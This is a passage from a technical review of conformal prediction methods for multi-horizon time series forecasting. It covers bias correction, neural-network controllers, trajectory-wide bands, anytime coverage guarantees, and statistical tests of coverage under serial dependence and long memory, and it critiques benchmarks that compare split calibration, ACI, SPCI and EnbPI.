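Adaptive conformal inference with absolute errors centres the interval on the forecast. If the forecaster becomes biased, the interval has to widen on both sides even though the extra misses are on one side. *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lade, J. and Kumar, 2026) estimates the bias at each horizon as a moving average of recent signed errors, with a weight of 0.05 on the newest. It shifts the interval by this estimate when the estimate is large compared with the usual spread of the errors. The long-run coverage guarantee still holds because the update depends only on whether each interval missed the outcome.

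The tests covered horizons of 1, 5, 12 and 24 steps on simulated series whose level and variance jumped halfway through. With a ridge regression that was not refitted after the jump, the correction lowered the interval score from 10.57 to 7.17, or 32%. With a random walk forecast, which adapts to a new level, it raised the score slightly, from 9.55 to 9.60.

On three real series, the correction made the score worse by 6%, 8% and 15%. Lade and colleagues call these losses statistically insignificant, but they used one-sided tests for improvement, which could not have detected harm. They compared the method only with plain adaptive conformal inference. Refitting the forecaster, or calibrating the two ends of the interval separately, might remove much of the same bias.

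### A neural network as controller

Li and Rodríguez replace the hand-written update with a neural network. The network takes past scores, thresholds and misses, along with other data such as web searches for flu symptoms, and predicts the next threshold at several coverage levels. Its training penalises poor quantile estimates, recent miss rates that differ from the target, and wide intervals. A final correction raises or lowers each threshold according to the miss rate in a recent window.

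The long-run theorem assumes that this correction stays bounded. In adaptive conformal inference, the proof begins by showing the corresponding bound, so the network's guarantee assumes much of what it should prove.

The network also addresses the crossings that can occur when intervals are updated separately. Suppose a user tracks an 80% and a 90% interval with γ = 0.05, and three outcomes in a row fall outside the first but inside the second. The working miscoverage level of the 80% interval drops from 0.2 to 0.08, while that of the 90% interval rises from 0.1 to 0.115, so the 80% interval becomes the wider one. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rejects epidemic forecasts with such crossings. On flu data, every forecast from conformal PID control had them. Li and Rodríguez train the network to avoid crossings and adjust its output again at forecast time.

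Li and Rodríguez tested the network on flu, COVID-19 hospital admissions, weather, electricity and server data, at four horizons each. They measured calibration by the average gap between stated and actual coverage over many levels. The network had the smallest gap in 19 of the 20 combinations. For weather ten steps ahead, the gap was 3.0 points, compared with 14.2 for adaptive conformal inference. The network had the best interval score in only nine combinations and tied in one. On the server data, it scored worse than adaptive conformal inference at every horizon. Some of the better calibration therefore came from wider intervals. They also sorted the crossed intervals of the other methods before scoring them, which hurt conformal PID control badly.

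### Adaptive bands for many trajectories

With many exchangeable series, a method can adapt along each series and still have an exact guarantee for the whole path. CAFHT (conformalized adaptive forecasting of heterogeneous trajectories), by Yanfei Zhou, Lars Lindemann and Matteo Sesia, runs adaptive conformal inference along each held-out series, which gives each its own band, wide where that series is hard to predict. The score of a series is the smallest amount by which its band must widen to contain the whole series. The method then widens the new series' band by the usual quantile of these scores.

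The same procedure builds each series' band from that series' own past, so the rank argument applies. The band contains the whole new series with probability at least 1 − α, however badly the adaptive step performs. A poor step size only makes the bands wider. The user has to choose the step size on separate series or account for the choice, as with any setting.

In the tests on independent sequences described earlier, CAFHT covered between 86.6% and 94.6% of paths, against a target of 90%. Its band for each step uses the outcomes up to the previous step. This suits a doctor following a patient through a hospital stay, but a grid operator who needs bands for all 24 hours at midnight cannot use one that depends on the load at noon.

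### Guarantees that hold at every moment

The long-run bound applies to observed misses. Fang instead controls the true miss rate, the probability that an interval misses given everything known when the user issues it. This rate can be high even when few misses have occurred. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average true miss rate since the start is at most α at all times simultaneously. This guarantee holds under any distribution shift, and the user can stop or act at any time without invalidating it.

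Fang's method changes the sum in step 2 of the earlier proof. Adaptive conformal inference sets the next level to α + γ(αt − number of misses). Fang adds a margin to the number of misses, large enough that, with probability 1 − δ, the total exceeds the sum of the true miss rates at all times. The method also includes a fixed reserve for misses that occur before the level reacts to a shift.

The guarantee requires infinite intervals at the start, because one bad early miss would put the average above the target. With α = δ = 0.05, the version in Fang's main comparison gives infinite intervals for at least the first 309 forecasts, almost 13 days of hourly data.

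In 500 simulated series of 10,000 steps with two abrupt shifts, the true average miss rate of split conformal prediction rose to about 8%, against a target of 5%. The average for adaptive conformal inference exceeded 5% at some time in almost every series, while the average for Fang's method never did. The highest average for Fang's method in each series had a median of 3.9%, so its intervals were somewhat wider than a 5% miss rate requires.

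A user may care more about the last month than about the whole record. Fang also gives a version for rolling windows, but its margin grows roughly like the square root of the elapsed time, so the window has to grow faster than that. If the window's length is fixed, the margin eventually exceeds the number of misses allowed, and with a 5% target the method then issues bounded intervals for at most 5% of the forecasts.

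The everything-or-nothing rule also passes this stricter test. Suppose the target is 10% and the rule returns the empty set at every tenth step and the whole line otherwise. Its true miss rate is 1 at every tenth step and 0 at all others, so the running average never exceeds 10%.

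## Testing coverage on time-ordered data

The everything-or-nothing rule meets a 90% target exactly, so a test has to measure more than the share of misses. It also has to distinguish faulty calibration from chance, since either could explain why a 90% forecast covers only 87% of outcomes in a year. Serial dependence makes both calibration and this distinction difficult because a year of hourly outcomes contains far fewer than 8,760 independent cases.

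### What to count

Misses should be counted separately at each horizon, because the average over horizons can look right even when the intervals are too wide for the first hour and too narrow for the last. *conformalForecast* reports coverage and width at each horizon, with rolling averages over time. A user who needs intervals to cover whole paths has to count the paths with no misses, because that number can't be calculated from the hourly counts.

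Misses can also bunch in time. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) reports the largest gap between the miss rate and its target over all windows of 100 and of 250 consecutive forecasts. *Local Matters* (2026) averages the shortfalls in coverage over all windows. Both numbers would be above zero even for a perfectly calibrated forecast. If every interval misses independently with probability 10%, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of ten separate windows of 100 forecasts has a miss rate more than five points from the target. The average shortfall over windows of 50 would then be about 1.7 points, which is the fair comparison for the 8.6 points that Auer and colleagues measured for HopCPT and the 5.6 points they measured for fixed weights.

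Coverage within known conditions also matters. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, simulated series that cycle through four regimes with different noise levels. Split conformal prediction covered 89.9% of outcomes overall but only 73% in its worst regime. But the groups have to be identifiable before the outcome. *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2026) sorts test cases by the size of their actual errors, which are known only afterward. With that grouping, even an ideal 90% interval for errors of constant spread covers every case in the lower nine tenths and none in the top tenth.

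Coverage has to be reported with interval width, and the Winkler score (the interval score used earlier to choose a window) combines them. For a 90% interval, raising the upper end by one megawatt adds 1 to the score of every forecast and subtracts 20 whenever the outcome is at least a megawatt above the original upper end. These effects balance when 5% of outcomes lie above the interval. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the interval from the true 5% quantile to the true 95% quantile has the lowest average score.

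The interval score is a weak check on coverage. With normal errors, an interval narrowed until it covers only 85% scores 2.4% worse than the ideal 90% interval, and one that covers 80% scores 8% worse. A method whose forecast errors are 3% smaller can therefore cover 85% and still score better than a method with the ideal 90% interval. *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series* splits the score into its width and its miss penalty, which shows how much of a gain comes from each.

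### What a year of data can show

A year of hourly data holds 365 separate 24-hour paths. If the regions cover each path independently with probability 90%, the share of paths covered has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/365), or 1.6 percentage points, so it will lie within about 3 points of 90% in 95% of such years. Narrowing that margin to 1 point would take about 3,460 paths, or nine and a half years of data.

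These figures assume that the threshold is exactly right. If the user calibrated it on another 365 paths, its error widens the margin to about 4.4 points. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) allows for chance in the test set by accepting coverage as low as 1.645 standard errors below the target. For 365 independent paths, that minimum is 87.4%, which does not allow for error in the threshold.

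Checking each hour of the day separately gives 365 outcomes for each hour and the same 3-point margin. With 24 such checks at the 5% level, a correct forecast fails 1.2 of them on average.

### Overlapping test windows

Starting a path at every hour gives 8,737 overlapping paths in the year, and applying the formula for independent cases to them gives a margin of only 0.6 points. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, measured the effect of this mistake on a different task, classifying human activity from wearable sensors. They simulated pairs of equally accurate classifiers and tested for a difference at the 5% level, treating all windows as independent. The test falsely found a difference in 5.4% of cases when the windows did not overlap, 8.5% at 50% overlap and 16.9% at 75% overlap.

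Using a standard error that accounts for the correlation between nearby windows lowered the last figure to 7.2%. On two real datasets, overlapping windows by 75% gave almost four times as many windows as no overlap, but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information.

Shi and colleagues' experiments concern differences in accuracy, but the same dependence between windows affects coverage tests. Neighbouring windows share raw observations, and errors persist from one window to the next, so a single bad hour produces a run of misses. Paths of 24 hours that start an hour apart overlap by 96%, more than in any setting Shi and colleagues tried. If the hourly errors are independent and a path's score is its largest error, a nominal 5% test that treats the 8,737 paths as independent would reject a perfectly calibrated region about 69% of the time.

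Shi and colleagues also tested claims about people who were not in the classifiers' training data. When people differed from one another, the window-level test had an error rate of 72.4%, and correcting for correlation within recordings lowered it only to 66.2%. Averaging each person's results first and then comparing people lowered it to 5.5%. A hospital that wants to know whether its regions cover new patients should likewise treat each patient as one observation.

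### Adjoining calibration and test blocks

Separate paths remove the overlap, but outcomes on neighbouring days can still resemble each other. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) worked out how much coverage varies in that case in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, the second paper by the group that tested the New York load forecasts. A user calibrates once on m scores, keeps the threshold fixed, and records the realised coverage, which is the share of the next N outcomes that the intervals cover.

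Let q be the true 1 − α quantile of the scores. A calibration block with unusually many scores below q gives a threshold that is too low, and by almost exactly the amount needed to lower coverage by the excess. Hence, for large blocks,

realised coverage − (1 − α) ≈ (share of test scores below q) − (share of calibration scores below q).

Both shares are averages over a stretch of the series, so if dependence fades fast enough, each is approximately normal, and so is their difference. The standard deviation of the difference is σ√(1/m + 1/N), where σ² is α(1 − α) multiplied by 1 + 2r₁ + 2r₂ + …, the same sum of correlations between coverage marks as in the effective number of scores. Zhai and colleagues believe this is the first central limit theorem for realised coverage in dependent data. In the storm example, with a year each for calibration and testing, realised coverage should fall within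 about 3.6 points of 90%, compared with 0.9 points if the hours were independent.

The test compares two blocks, so a rejection means that the scores changed between them by more than they would in a stationary series with this much dependence. It doesn't detect intervals that are too narrow in every storm if both blocks contain the usual number of storms.

The user estimates σ by cutting the calibration record into blocks and measuring how much coverage varies between them. Zhai and colleagues tried this on two simulated series with changing volatility, using 10,000 runs of each and calibration and test blocks of equal size. With 524,288 scores in each block, the spread of realised coverage was 1.40 times the value for exchangeable scores in the first series and 1.97 times in the second. Tests at the 5% level that ignored the dependence rejected correct coverage 16% of the time in the first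 series and 32% in the second. More data did not lower these rejection rates, because the true spread and the spread assumed under exchangeability shrink at the same rate.

With the block estimate, the error rates were 5.5% and 5.6%. At 512 scores they were still 10.5% and 12.9%, because there were only eight blocks to estimate σ from. Replacing the normal critical values with wider ones from Student's t distribution lowered them to 4.8% and 6.2%.

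### Coverage under strong long memory

The theorem requires the correlations between coverage marks to have a finite sum, and this can fail when the series has long memory. In the Gaussian series described earlier, memory is stronger when b is smaller. The correlation between coverage marks falls like the square of the correlation between errors, because whether a symmetric interval covers the outcome depends only on the size of the error. The sum is finite if b is above 3/4, and realised coverage is then approximately normal with the usual square-root rate. At exactly 3/4 the limit is still normal, but the rate is slightly slower.

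When b is below 3/4, the spread shrinks only like m^(1−2b), and the limiting distribution is no longer normal. It comes from the Rosenblatt process, which describes sums of squares of strongly dependent normal values. A few slow fluctuations dominate such a sum, however long the record. In simulations at b = 0.6, the middle 95% of coverages ran from 84.3% to 94.0%, even with more than a million scores in each block, or about 120 years of hourly data.

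Zhai and colleagues handle this case by block sampling. They take a short stretch of the calibration record, calibrate on it, and measure coverage on the stretch that follows. They repeat this from every starting point to get a distribution of coverage errors for short blocks. They then shrink this distribution to the full block size, using a memory exponent estimated from the forecast errors. The method needs no assumption about which of the three cases applies.

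The table shows how often three nominal 5% tests rejected correct coverage. The bootstrap joins random blocks of past scores into artificial records, and the normal test uses a standard error corrected for correlation.

| b | Scores per block | Block sampling | Block bootstrap | Corrected normal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4,096 | 8.9% | 11.0% | 10.8% |
| 0.9 | 1,048,576 | 5.2% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
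| 0.75 | 4,096 | 10.1% | 17.1% | 16.1% |
| 0.75 | 1,048,576 | 4.3% | 13.0% | 12.9% |
| 0.6 | 4,096 | 13.9% | 32.1% | 27.5% |
| 0.6 | 1,048,576 | 5.7% | 44.4% | 43.8% |

At b = 0.6 the two standard corrections get worse with more data, because both discard dependence that reaches beyond a block.

Zhai and colleagues applied the method to day-ahead load forecasts for New England. They corrected the forecasts for calendar effects using data from 2023, calibrated on 2024 and tested on 2025. The margin was ±549 megawatts, and the intervals covered 91.2% of hours against a target of 90%. Block sampling gives a range of 84.4% to 93.5%, which easily contains the observed coverage. The difference from the target looks significant only if the scores are treated as exchangeable, in which case coverage should lie between 89.1% and 90.9%.

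That range is uncertain. The stretches were 424 hours long, so the year contains only about ten separate pairs. Each pair compares one 18-day period with the next, whereas the real test compares two full years, each with all its seasons. If errors are larger in summer, the seasonal change widens the range. But block sampling rejected too often at this sample size in the simulations, which suggests that its ranges tend to be too narrow. The 91.2% is probably still unremarkable, but a test with a range this wide could also miss a real shortfall of four points.

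Yearly coverage in New York varied over almost the same range, so persistent errors might explain much of that variation without any drift.

### Comparing two methods

A comparison between two methods can be more precise than a test of either one, because both face the same shocks and the difference between their results varies less than the results themselves. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) uses the Winkler score as its main measure. It resamples the same blocks of consecutive test dates for both methods. For each series, it also applies the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the average difference in score is zero.

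Opoku and Banahene used nine public series with four forecast origins each. Because the four origins share a series, their main test uses only one average per series, and the smallest p-value it can give is about 0.004. They also warn that three of the series have only 10, 20 and 31 test points per origin. With ten test points, even a perfect method with independent misses is off the 90% target by 7 percentage points on average. On these data, conformal PID control and adaptive conformal inference with scaled errors came closest to 90% coverage. Weighting past errors by how closely the series at that time resembled its current state did no better than plain adaptive conformal inference.

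### Where plain split calibration held its own

Three studies compare several families of methods. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (January 2026) benchmarks them on monthly sales. Stocker and colleagues' November 2025 review uses simulations. In *Report the Floor*, Manokhin (2026) uses a very simple forecast, the last observed value, and calibrates it on the absolute changes from one step to the next.

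| Study and data | Target | Plain split calibration | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales benchmark: over 3,000 monthly series, 12 months ahead, ARIMA | 90% | Reached the target, best Winkler score | Adaptive conformal inference reached it; EnbPI and SPCI did not |
| Stocker and colleagues: stationary simulations, one step ahead, autoregression | 90% | About 90%, narrow intervals | EnbPI about 90%, with the widest intervals |
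| Stocker and colleagues: the same forecaster after a jump in the mean | 90% | About 84% | Adaptive conformal inference and EnbPI about 90% |
| Manokhin: 2,217 real series, one step ahead | 95% | 91% | SPCI 89% and adaptive conformal inference 90%, with better scores |
| Manokhin: six seasonal datasets, 24 or 30 steps ahead | 95% | 76% | Seasonal version 85%, a neural network 66% |

The first round of the sales benchmark found no significant difference in score among split calibration at each horizon, adaptive conformal inference and the ARIMA model's own intervals. With more series, split calibration ranked first and adaptive conformal inference third. The ranking does not show how large the differences are, and with enough series even a tiny difference becomes significant. The benchmark also put a Bonferroni method at a disadvantage by scoring it on the width of its intervals at single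 horizons, although the method is designed to cover whole paths.

Stocker and colleagues generated 900 points per series, split equally among training, calibration and testing, and repeated each setting 50 times. On stationary series, most methods covered about 90%, but a version that calibrates on blocks of two or three values fell short throughout. In the harder setting, the mean rose by one standard deviation of the noise at the first test point, and they did not refit the forecaster.

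Some of the reported recoveries in coverage after the jump are hard to explain. Plain split calibration covered about 84%, which is unsurprising because its threshold came entirely from before the jump. Exponential and linear weights reached about 90%, yet according to the paper they also used only scores from before the jump, and reweighting those scores should have left coverage near 84%. Adaptive conformal inference also recovered with a step size of 0.001. At a 16% miss rate, that step size lowers the working level by less than 0.02 over 300 forecasts, which would raise average coverage to only about 85%. The code may have let new scores into the calibration set.

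In Manokhin's one-step test, each series had 800 training values and 300 test values. SPCI had a better Winkler score (lower is better) than the last-value interval on 76% of the series, and on the median series the last-value interval's score was 29% higher. The last-value interval was wider than those of the adaptive methods that beat it, but all of those methods fell well short of 95% coverage. The learned methods forecast with a regression on recent values, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of calibration.

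The same last-value interval ranked last on the seasonal data. It sets its threshold from one-step errors and reuses it at every horizon, a mistake the sales benchmark avoided. In a random walk, a 95% threshold for one step covers only 31% of outcomes 24 steps ahead. On four hourly datasets, the interval's coverage fell from 99% to 64% as the horizon grew.

SPCI's ranking varies most from study to study. It covered 90% or more in tests by the KOWCPI and HopCPT developers, but fell furthest below the target on monthly sales, where each series provides only twelve errors a year. In tests with the software package *pyconformal* (2026), SPCI covered 85% and EnbPI 89% on strongly autocorrelated errors, against a target of 90%.

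Even within Manokhin's study, the winner depends on where the series came from. The table shows the five largest collections.

| Collection | Series | Share on which SPCI beat the last-value interval |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 862 | 96% |
| LOTSA (mixed sources) | 440 | 67% |
| Electricity | 321 | 57% |
| Monash archive (mixed sources) | 272 | 84% |
| METR-LA (Los Angeles traffic) | 207 | 29% |

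SPCI won on all 21 weather series and lost on all eight series in the smallest collection. Road traffic makes up 39% of the total, so it largely determines SPCI's overall share of wins, which is 76%. That share falls to 62% if each of the nine collections counts equally.
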